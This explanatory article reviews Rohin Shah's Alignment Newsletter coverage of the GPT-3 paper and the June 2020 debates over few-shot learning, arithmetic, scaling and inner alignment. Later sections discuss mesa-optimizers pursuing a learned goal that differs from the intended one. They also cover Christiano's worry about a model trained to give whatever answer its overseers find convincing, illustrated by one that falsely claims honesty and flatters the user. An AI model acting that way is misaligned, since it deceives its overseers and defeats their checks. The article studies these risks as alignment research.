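# The Alignment Newsletter on GPT-3, June 2020

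## The newsletter and the GPT-3 paper

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email that summarised new research on AI alignment, the field concerned with building AI systems that do what people want. Rohin Shah founded it in 2018, as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote most of it. In June 2020 he used it to report on *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which the AI company OpenAI had released at the end of May. The paper introduced GPT-3, a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. GPT-3 was far larger than its predecessors and could attempt many tasks after reading a few examples, with no further training. Shah posted the summary and opinion he planned for the newsletter as a comment on the forum LessWrong, and this account of his views relies on that planned text.

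### The newsletter

Shah began a doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved in the fourth year to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to the introduction to Shah's talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*. The newsletter started there in April 2018. Its entries summarised a paper or post, with the summariser's name in brackets, and then gave that person's judgement of the work under a label such as "Rohin's opinion". *AN 130 A new AI x-risk podcast and reviews of the field*, an issue from some months after the GPT-3 report, has the same layout.

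People other than Rohin Shah wrote some of the newsletter's items. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) listed eight active summarisers, who could all choose to be paid, and a separate publisher, Georg Arndt. Shah recalled in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) that the extra help returned the newsletter to a weekly schedule after a summer of fortnightly issues. By the time of that retrospective, more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries.

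The mailing list had 889 subscribers after one year and 2,443 after three, in April 2021, when about 39% of them, or roughly 950 people, opened a typical issue. By May 2022 the list had passed 2,600, according to the EA Forum's page *Alignment Newsletter*. Although small for a publication, this readership was large for a research field of a few hundred people. Shah warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work, because the choice of items depended partly on how well they fitted Shah's own understanding of alignment. An entry is good evidence of what one well-placed researcher thought and passed on to colleagues, but much weaker evidence of what the field believed.

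### GPT-3 and its training

A language model like GPT-3 works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. A GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in its network, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next in real text. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

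A language model's predictions are usually scored by the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct continuation. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. The previous best for a model not trained on that collection was 35.8.

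The design was nearly that of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, with a change to the pattern in which some layers connect each token to earlier ones. What changed was size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. In between, other groups had built models of 8, 11 and 17 billion. (A few models had reported 50 or 100 billion parameters, but these were "sparse": they used only a small fraction of the parameters on any one token.)

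Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens and had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 words. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, so it limits how many examples a user can supply. The team could see how each ability changed with size while most other things stayed fixed. Loss kept falling along the smooth curve that earlier work on scaling had predicted, with at most a slight departure at the top end.

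GPT-3's training text came from five collections. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 60% of it, and WebText2, a set of pages found through links, supplied another 22%. Two collections of books supplied about 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. Common Crawl was by far the largest collection, at 410 billion tokens, and training covered less than half of it. Training went through Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens more than three times.

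The team sampled the collections it considered higher-quality more often than their size would warrant. It also cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, using a classifier that favoured pages resembling WebText, Wikipedia and books. About 93% of the words were English.

The computation behind a model like this is easy to estimate. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six. So:

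training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The paper's exact parameter count for GPT-3 is 174.6 billion, and 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion gives about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which matches the paper's figure. The estimate leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another and typically adds less than 10%.

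For comparison, Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, took about 382 petaflop/s-days to train. GPT-3 had sixteen times as many parameters but used less than ten times the computation, partly because it trained on 300 billion tokens and T5 on a trillion. OpenAI deliberately chose to train very large models on comparatively little text per parameter, based on its earlier scaling research.

### Four ways of posing a task

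Before GPT-3, the standard way to get a language model to do something useful was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task, changing its parameters. This worked well, but each new task typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A fine-tuned model could also learn accidental patterns in a narrow set of examples, so that its test score overstated its real ability.

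Brown and colleagues left the parameters alone and put the task into the prompt, the text given to a language model, which it then continues. They distinguished three versions of this by the number of worked examples in the prompt, which they call *K*. Translation from English to French shows the difference:

| Setting | What the model receives | Do the parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Thousands of pairs such as "bread → pain" as training data; afterwards, "cheese →" | Yes |
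| Few-shot | "Translate English to French. bread → pain, dog → chien, house → maison, cheese →" | No |
| One-shot | "Translate English to French. bread → pain, cheese →" | No |
| Zero-shot | "Translate English to French. cheese →" | No |

In the few-shot setting, *K* was usually between 10 and 100, as many examples as the context window would hold. The team drew them at random from each benchmark's training set. For multiple-choice questions, the team computed the probability GPT-3 assigned to each possible answer and counted the most probable one as its choice, so the model did not have to write anything.

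"Few-shot" is a slightly generous description, because the team consulted more examples than the few dozen GPT-3 worked from. Where a benchmark had a separate development set, the team tried several values of *K* on it and used the best one for the final test.

Zero-shot testing is the hardest of the three settings, and sometimes unfairly so, because the instructions can leave the format of the answer unclear. A person asked to make a table of world records for the 200 metres would want to know what the table should look like. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, as the fairest comparison with people, who often get a single example along with their instructions.

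### Learning from the prompt

The paper uses the term "in-context learning" for a model's improvement at a task from what the prompt contains, such as examples, with no change to its parameters. It attributes a next-word predictor's ability to do this to meta-learning, which means training a system so that it can adapt quickly to new tasks.

The argument involves two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, which changes the parameters slowly over billions of tokens. The inner loop takes place inside a single stretch of text. A large and varied collection of text already contains many small repeated tasks, so nobody has to design them. One example is a web page that lists English words with their French equivalents. A model that picks up the pattern after three lines will predict the fourth better than one that does not, so training favours parameters that pick up patterns quickly. If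 this is right, larger models should absorb more such skills and gain more from examples than small ones do.

"Learning" may be too strong a word, though, as the paper says in a footnote. Its terms are meant to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from training. The discussion of limitations describes a spectrum, from tasks whose training examples are just like those in the test, to tasks that appeared in training in another format, to wholly new skills. Translation must come from training, since thirty word pairs aren't enough to learn French. The paper describes unscrambling words and using invented ones as the most likely cases of real learning. It leaves the question open, and much of the argument over the paper was about this question.

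### Results

The headline results came from question answering. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions, which GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up. CoQA tests a model on a series of questions about a passage. Its F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
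| TriviaQA (accuracy, %) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| WebQuestions (accuracy, %) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Winograd (accuracy, %) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| QuAC (F1) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE, high school (accuracy, %) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The earlier TriviaQA record belonged to a fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents, and GPT-3 beat it without looking anything up. The seven points that GPT-3 gained from examples are harder to interpret, because the examples do not contain the answers to the test questions. Presumably they show what sort of answer is wanted. Results on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, support this explanation. Examples nearly tripled GPT-3's accuracy there, and the GPT-3 paper suggests that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model.

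LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, shows how examples can help. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the next word must be the last, so a language model also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. Presenting the task as filling in a blank, with several solved examples, raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, compared with a previous record of 68.0%. With a single example, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none. The few-shot format also lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so the ability to use the examples seems to depend on model size.

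Brown and colleagues stress this pattern. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with the number of parameters, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. They warn against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. The caution is sensible, since the average mixes tests where guessing earns a third of the marks with tests where it earns almost nothing. Not every task followed the trend. On Winograd, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, examples made no clear difference.

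GPT-3 also did poorly on several tests. ANLI gives the model two pieces of text and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Guessing scores about 33%. The seven smaller models scored about the same, and GPT-3 with examples reached 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the test's three rounds. On QuAC, a set of dialogues between a teacher and a student, it scored 13 points below an early fine-tuned baseline. On RACE, which uses English exams from Chinese schools, it got about half as many questions right as the best fine-tuned system. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that reading strictly from left to right may put a model at a disadvantage when it has to compare two passages or go back over a long one, but it does not test this by training a model of another design at that scale.

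People were worse at spotting GPT-3's prose than the benchmarks might suggest. The team asked about 80 Americans per model to judge whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine. Participants were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Test questions in the training text

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training data may include the tests used to evaluate it. The GPT-3 team tried to delete overlapping passages before training, but a bug left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so the team measured the effect of the overlap afterwards. It flagged every test example that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 words long, with the training text, then scored GPT-3 again on only the unflagged examples. A clear drop would suggest that memorization had inflated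 the original score.

Most scores did not drop, although the check flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks. The TriviaQA score went from 71.2% to 71.3%. The paper marked its PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell by three points, but a model 25 times smaller showed a similar fall, which suggests that the flagged questions were simply easier. On Winograd, the score fell from 88.6% to 86.2%, and the team found 132 of the 273 test items in the training text. The team left out several language-modelling tests because the training text contained nearly all of their material.

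The method was of very little use for some benchmarks. It flagged all but 38 of QuAC's 7,353 examples, so the team had to inspect matches by hand. In the matches they inspected, the training data contained the background passages but not the questions and answers. A search for identical runs of words will also miss reworded questions. The check makes it unlikely that GPT-3's main results came from memorisation, but it doesn't measure how much training on similar questions helped.

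## Shah's reading of the paper and the dispute over few-shot learning

In his planned text, Rohin Shah summarizes the GPT-3 paper and gives his opinion of it. He claims that training on sufficiently varied tasks can produce general reasoning, that GPT-3 needs too many examples to identify a task, and that the results lend some support to a concern in AI safety called inner alignment. LessWrong readers were arguing about the first two claims around the same time, under a post that called the paper disappointing.

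### General reasoning from varied text

Shah had long heard people "quietly hypothesizing" that gradient descent could lead to general reasoning if the training tasks were diverse enough, and called the paper a powerful demonstration of this hypothesis. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. Some earlier meta-learning methods took a few of these steps on the examples of each new task, but GPT-3 takes none.

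Part of Shah's evidence was that few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. Shah thought this suggested that larger models have more incentive to learn general reasoning, and noted that the paper does not claim this outright. But the trend could also be explained by larger models being better at recognising which of their existing skills a prompt requires. Tasks that are rare or absent in the training text are therefore more informative, and among these, arithmetic struck Shah most.

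### The arithmetic test

Brown and colleagues wrote ten kinds of arithmetic problem in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and generated 2,000 random instances of each. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. In the few-shot setting, the model read 50 solved problems (*K* = 50) before each new one.

With those examples, GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition and 98.9% on two-digit subtraction. On three-digit numbers, it got about 80% for addition and 94% for subtraction. Accuracy fell to 25–26% for four digits and 9–10% for five. GPT-3 also solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplication problems and 21.3% of problems like 9 × (7 + 5), which combine three one-digit numbers.

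Smaller models did much worse. This table gives the accuracy on two-digit addition, in per cent, for the four largest:

| Parameters | No examples | 1 example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

None of the four smallest models got above 4.5%. On three-digit addition with 50 examples, accuracy rose from 8.4% at 13 billion parameters to about 80% at 175 billion.

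To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit problems in their test. They looked for each addition problem written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000. A matching search for subtraction problems found 2 of the 2,000. They also found that in its wrong answers GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation instead of looking up the answer in a memorised table.

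Asya Bergal objected on LessWrong that forgotten carries could instead be evidence of memorisation. A model that had memorised only the 100 sums of single digits, and applied them column by column, would make this mistake. For 48 + 76, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, drop the 1 instead of carrying it, add 4 and 7 to get 11, and answer 114 instead of 124.

The objection is right about the errors, but GPT-3's accuracy rules out the simplest version of it. Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time. A model that never carried would therefore get 55% of two-digit additions right, and 0.55² or about 30% of three-digit ones. GPT-3 got 100% and 80%, so it must usually have handled the carry somehow. (For five digits the same method would score 0.55⁴, or about 9%, which is roughly what GPT-3 managed, so the scores alone say little about how it handled the longest sums.)

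Literal memorisation of three-digit sums also looks unlikely, but the search was narrow. It covered only three-digit problems, and a model could more easily memorise two-digit additions, since there are only 10,000 of them. Another commenter pointed out that sums also occur in ordinary prose, such as a diet plan that gives 350 calories for breakfast, with 200 from one food and 150 from another. The search would have missed these. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of later research, reports that models' arithmetic accuracy correlates strongly with how often the numbers appear in text, which suggests that familiarity matters even where exact copying does not explain the result.

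### Invented and scrambled words

Shah's summary also quoted a test in which GPT-3 had to use a made-up word in a sentence. The prompt first gave one complete example, written by a person, about a furry animal called a "whatpu". It then defined a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

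The test had six items, but a person wrote the first answer, so GPT-3 answered only five. Brown and colleagues judged all of its sentences correct or at least plausible, though the last, in which people "screeghed at each other", was awkward for a verb that meant swinging a sword at something. The team did not discard or retry any prompts. Even so, five successes are weak evidence of reliability. A model that succeeded 60% of the time would still get five out of five in about 8% of such tests.

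The word-scrambling tests were much larger, with 10,000 words each, and are better evidence that GPT-3 can learn a task from a prompt. In one, the model had to recover a word with a random symbol or space inserted between its letters. It got 8.3% right with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. In another, the letters were rotated, so that "inevitably" became "lyinevitab", and it got 3.7%, 21.7% and 37.9%. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 seems to learn these tasks at test time, because it could hardly do them without examples and such puzzles are probably uncommon in training text.

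But GPT-3 scored under 0.5% at restoring words spelled backwards, even after 100 examples, although reversing a word is simpler for a person than solving an anagram. GPT-3 reads tokens, not letters, which makes all of these puzzles harder for it and may explain the failure. The failure still counts against a strong reading of Shah's first claim, under which a model that has learned to reason can work out any simple rule from examples.

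### How many examples should addition need?

Shah's main criticism of GPT-3 was that it takes too long to identify a task. Shah argued that it shouldn't need 50 examples to identify addition, because there are no rival versions of addition to rule out. Shah also thought that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given score, and that some "strength" of general reasoning was therefore increasing.

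The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) raised the same question in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, a post written in the days after the GPT-3 paper's release. The blogger, who had spent much time fine-tuning GPT-2 and ran a Tumblr bot on it, asked what information the 50th example could give a model that the first 49 had not.

A short calculation shows how little. Imagine an ideal reader who considers 100 tasks equally likely, one of which is ordinary addition, so the odds on addition start at 1 to 99. Suppose that under any other task the correct sum would appear by chance once in 100 times. By Bayes' rule, each correct example then multiplies the odds on addition by 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100:

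odds on addition after *n* examples = (1/99) × 100ⁿ

After one example the probability of addition is about 50%. After two it is 99%, and after three 99.99%.

The "trollish" systems in the post's joke match addition 98% of the time, which makes them harder to rule out. Each correct example multiplies the odds in favor of ordinary addition by only 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. If the reader starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for ordinary addition over the trollish kind, the odds rise to about 2,691 to 1 after 49 examples and 2,746 to 1 after 50. The 50th example raises the probability of ordinary addition from 99.963% to 99.964%.

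GPT-3's results fit this calculation better than either critic suggested. The model scored 99.6% on two-digit addition with one example, so it did not need the 50 that the team chose to supply. The extra examples did help on harder sums. Going from 1 to 50 raised accuracy from 65.5% to about 80% for three-digit addition and from 14.0% to 25.5% for four-digit addition. If one example is enough to show that the task is addition when the numbers have two digits, it is presumably enough when they have four. So the other 49 examples seem to have made the arithmetic itself more reliable, and the paper does not explain how. Even more strangely, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse with 50 examples than with one.

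### What the critique disputed

The post's broader complaint was that the paper shows surprisingly little learning from examples, given its title. Most of its graphs plot performance against parameter count, and few against *K*. One graph that uses *K* covers SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and nostalgebraist described its line as pretty flat after the first example. GPT-3 averaged 58.2 with no examples, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32, so the first example added 10.7 points and the next 31 added 4.3 in total. The other graph shows much larger gains, on the symbol-removal task. The blogger missed it on a first reading and later found it more impressive, but doubted that it showed much about understanding language.

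The invented-word test struck nostalgebraist as more remarkable than most of the paper. Developmental linguists give children similar tasks, and earlier language models had struggled with them. In the post, nostalgebraist asked why the team had tried this task only a handful of times when it had measured some 40 others in detail.

According to the post, GPT-3 might have learned ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text, or it might have a general ability to pick up formal rules, including those of arithmetic. If it has only the arithmetic skill, examples in the prompt should hardly matter, because that skill already includes knowing what a plus sign means. If it has the general ability, examples should matter a great deal, but such an ability would be astonishing in a language model. The arithmetic test cannot show which of the two GPT-3 has.

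In the replies, nostalgebraist proposed testing for the general ability with "fake arithmetics", whose invented rules give familiar symbols new meanings. A model with the ability should do about as well on fake arithmetic as on the real kind, or slightly worse, and far better than guessing. Its score should depend more on how simple the rules are than on how closely they resemble ordinary arithmetic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied AI forecasting, suggested a version with a made-up operation, "@". The prompt would give results such as 3@7 = 8 and 4@4 = 3 and then ask for 2@7. Another commenter, dxu, added that many people would fail such a test, which resembles items on IQ tests, so a failure would not show that a model cannot reason at all.

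One reader argued that GPT-3 almost certainly had the general ability, because its parameters stay fixed and any improvement from examples must happen while it reads the prompt. That doesn't follow, because recognising a familiar task also happens then.

### Sudden jumps with size

Much of the argument in the replies was about larger models. Nostalgebraist thought few-shot performance on many benchmarks had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well below that of fine-tuned systems. One of these benchmarks was WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC, no better than guessing, while the best fine-tuned system scored 76.1%.

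In reply, dxu argued that a flat curve need not stay flat. He listed eight tasks, including arithmetic, symbol removal and the hardest round of ANLI, on which performance had barely changed over several model sizes and then risen sharply, and compared this to a phase change in physics. dxu thought GPT-3's failures might therefore reflect abilities that had yet to appear. After rechecking the graphs, nostalgebraist concluded that the supposed jumps could not be distinguished from noise.

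Each side was right about some of the tasks. On CB, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, the five largest models scored 69.6%, 67.9%, 60.7%, 66.1% and 82.1%. The scores vary so much that the final rise is hard to interpret. But noise can't explain the arithmetic results. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose by more than 70 percentage points between the two largest models, while the sampling error with 2,000 problems is about one point.

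Accuracy can jump suddenly even when a model's loss is improving steadily. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020) includes tests of how the loss on correct answers changes with model size. The loss fell smoothly as models grew, both on arithmetic and on simple questions about the first and second presidents of the United States. The answers to the questions about presidents changed in stages. Very small models assigned little probability to any president, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right.

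This evidence weakens the case for reading a flat curve as a permanent limit, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-3 reasons generally, since a specific skill such as addition could appear just as suddenly. A later reply in the same thread weakens that case further. According to the reply, Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on WiC by rewording the prompt, without fine-tuning, after Brown and colleagues had tried several wordings without success. A low few-shot score can therefore reflect a poor prompt as well as a missing ability.

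In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, especially the view that calling few-shot learning "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion. But nostalgebraist conceded that it was wrong to call this about the least interesting paper of its kind, and that learning what happens at such a scale was valuable even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". The blogger also admitted having wrongly assumed that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting only as a way to study the model, and being "blindsided" when OpenAI released GPT-3 as a service that people would use through prompts.

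### Inner alignment

Shah's third claim draws on an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that reduce the loss. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but does no searching, so it is not an optimizer.

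Training might produce a neural network that is itself an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whichever one happened to work well in training, and may differ from the one the programmers set. They give the example of an agent trained to reach the doors in a maze where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the two are indistinguishable in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned objective match the one used in training.

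This is a danger only if ordinary training produces networks with powerful general abilities that nobody specifically designed. Shah thought GPT-3 provided some evidence that it can, because GPT-3 adapted to tasks described in a prompt after being trained only to predict text. Shah took this as evidence that networks learn to "reason generally", but not that they learn to search for ways to reach a goal of their own.

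Under the 2019 definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Brown and colleagues measured only behaviour, so even perfect scores would not show whether GPT-3 carried out a search or applied a large collection of learned rules.

Shah also doubted that the definition identified the right danger, and pointed readers to *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, which argues that even humans would not qualify, since most human optimization is implicit. In a separate opinion on that post, Shah strongly agreed with it, but disclosed that its author had written it just after the two had talked. Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 sense, but still expected a broader version of the problem, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended goal does not. A small network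 that does no search can show this problem. One trained in a simple game with chests and keys learned to head for the nearest key, as if collecting keys were the aim.

GPT-3 is evidence about only half of this broader problem. Its results suggest that abilities can carry over to new tasks, but they show no sign of a wrong goal, since training on next-word prediction rewards adapting to a prompt. The evidence about abilities also depends on Shah's first claim. If GPT-3 was mostly recognising tasks from its training text, its results are much weaker evidence of what a network might learn to do in unfamiliar situations.

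### Misuse

Brown and colleagues had been monitoring forums on disinformation, malware and fraud, and Shah's summary also passed on their finding that people discussed misusing language models but had not deployed them successfully. Threat analysts told the team that the models might not yet be worth a major investment for well-funded attackers, because nobody had convincingly shown that they beat existing ways of producing text and they were still hard to control. But the team suspected that researchers would eventually develop models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more.

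## Language models, scaling and timelines in the other June discussions

In the weeks after Shah's report on GPT-3, the newsletter returned to language models several times, mostly in items about other research. Readers and bloggers meanwhile argued about how capable larger models could become, and a few gave numerical estimates.

### Following plain-language instructions

Issue #103 of the Alignment Newsletter, sent on 10 June, highlighted two papers about agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. Neither newsletter item mentions GPT-3. The papers used language models for a narrower task, turning a sentence into numbers that another network could use as input.

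Felix Hill and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. A simple template can produce commands for such training, such as "lift the" followed by the name of an object. But an agent trained only on these commands may fail when a person says "could you pick up that pencil". The team's method, SHIFTT, passes each template command through a pretrained language model such as BERT, an earlier Google model that learned by filling in missing words. The agent uses the output and its visual input to choose an action. Once trained, it can follow commands in people's own words, even when their structure differs from the template. These commands go through the same language model, and the agent needs no further training.

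Corey Lynch and colleagues worked on robots, for which labelled instructions are scarce. They started with recordings of people operating a robot with no particular goal. Annotators watched short clips and wrote an instruction that each clip would fulfil. Only a small share of clips needed an instruction, because the final image of every clip could also serve as its goal. One network turned images into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a goal), and another did the same for sentences. A third network, shared by both kinds of goal, learned to imitate the recorded movements. It could learn how to move from the many image goals and use the few written ones to connect movement to language.

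The resulting system followed long sequences of instructions and beat an earlier method that received its goals as images. Using a pretrained language model for the sentences improved it further. It also handled odd synonyms and instructions translated from another language with Google Translate.

Nicholas Joseph, who summarised the SHIFTT paper, thought this approach moved some of the alignment problem out of the agent and into the language model, which must work out what people mean. Developers train the language model separately, so they could test it for safety before building an agent on it. Joseph thought the approach might also compete well with reward modelling, which needs a new model of what people want for each task.

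Joseph worried that people express their values badly, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and that language may not carry enough information about complex preferences anyway. He added that even a precise command is safe only if developers can verify that the model interprets it correctly, which is hard because language models are difficult to understand and contain harmful biases. The experiments don't address the problem of badly expressed values. They show that a language model can connect unfamiliar wording to a familiar task, but checking whether a robot pressed the right button is much easier than checking whether it interpreted someone's values correctly.

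Robert, whose full name the issue doesn't give, summarised the robotics paper and was more straightforwardly positive. Robert thought the paper showed that sentences and images can share one set of embeddings, and that large language models can improve agents that take instructions. Robert also expected the method to scale well, because a pretrained language model might reduce the number of human labels needed.

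### Inaccessible information

That month, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a problem that applies to Joseph's plan to test the language model first. Shah summarised the problem in issue #104 of the Alignment Newsletter, sent on 18 June.

If a language model predicts what Alice will say next, its developers can check the predictions against what she says, so Christiano calls information about her words accessible. Information also counts as accessible if a model trained on checkable facts would generalize correctly to it, as when a model trained to predict the next day also predicts the next month. To predict Alice's words well, the model probably has to represent something about her thoughts. But information about her thoughts is inaccessible, because nobody can check it directly and there is no obvious way to extract it from the model.

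The developers could also train the model to answer "What is Alice thinking?" But without the true answers, they can only reward answers that are plausible and consistent. Two different models would then score well. One translates its representation of Alice's thoughts into words. The other predicts which answer its trainers will find most convincing and gives that answer. Christiano worried that training might favour the second, because a capable model already has what it needs to predict its trainers' reactions, while describing its own representations requires extra mechanisms.

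Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a later explanation of research that grew out of this problem, imagines a conversation with a model of the second kind. When asked whether it is now completely honest, the model says yes because the person is most likely to believe that answer. When asked for an important insight, it delights the person by saying that all problems are the fault of their outgroup.

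Christiano's argument for danger has three premises. First, people care about inaccessible facts, such as whether others are really happy and not just saying so. Second, AI systems that use inaccessible facts will outcompete those that can't. Third, some of those systems will be able to use such facts to pursue their own long-term goals. Christiano compared people who rely only on checkable measures to a company run entirely by tests of easily measured results. The company would use up everything it did not measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

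Shah thought the idea important but "deceptively hard to reason about". He often pictured alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning still works when carried much further than usual. If an AI system's reasoning also still works when carried further, the main risk is that the system applies it to the wrong goal, and the problem is again what the system is trying to do. Christiano's argument was theoretical, with no experiments on GPT-3 or any other model. Still, it identifies a gap in Joseph's plan, because ordinary tests can only reward or reject answers that testers know how to judge.

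### GPT-3 as a product

On 11 June OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive a continuation. In the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah reported this as notable because it was, to Shah's knowledge, OpenAI's first commercial application. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, confirmed that it was the organisation's first commercial product, and OpenAI (2020) described it the same way when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft that September.

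In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) said that customers could "program" the service with a few examples of what they wanted, although success varied with the complexity of the task. They could also fine-tune a model on their own examples or on human feedback.

The API also let OpenAI respond to misuse. It opened as a private beta, and OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used it for harassment, spam or disguised political campaigns. In answers updated that September, OpenAI said it could not have cut off access if it had published the model. Its other reasons for not publishing were that sales would help fund its research and that few organisations apart from large companies could afford to run such a big model.

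### Pinker, Russell and the limits of scale

Issue #104 also included Shah's summary of a conversation between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, hosted by Lucas Perry. The two disagreed about the danger of AI. Russell thought superintelligence reasonably likely by the end of the century, while Pinker thought it unlikely soon and preferred to focus on clear risks such as climate change. But both argued that enlarging existing deep learning models would not be enough to produce general intelligence, which would also require reasoning, symbol manipulation and few-shot learning, abilities that the models of the time mostly lacked.

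A reader commented on the Alignment Newsletter that GPT-3 seemed to do all three, "albeit at a rudimentary level", noting that it could add numbers and unscramble words. The reader asked whether Perry had recorded the conversation before GPT-3 came out.

This is a fair reply to the claim that current models lack these abilities, at least for few-shot learning, which GPT-3's benchmark scores demonstrate. It is weaker on reasoning, because people dispute what the arithmetic results mean. It also doesn't refute the broader view, which would take an argument that these rudimentary abilities will keep improving, since they might stop long before they amount to general intelligence.

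### Gwern's case for scaling

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made that argument at length, first in a monthly newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and then in an essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, since revised. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can get ever more sophisticated behaviour just by training larger networks on more varied data. Gwern had been highly skeptical of this in 2004 and now wrote, "I was wrong and they were right."

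Gwern's main evidence was that the gains had not slowed. After the other large models of 2019 and early 2020, Gwern had expected returns to start diminishing by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had nearly twice that number and its loss still followed the predicted curve. The GPT-3 paper fitted the curve with a formula in which *C* is the training computation in petaflop/s-days:

loss ≈ 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

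Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 10%. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3, with *C* = 3,640, and 1.24 (28% lower) for a model with a thousand times the computation.

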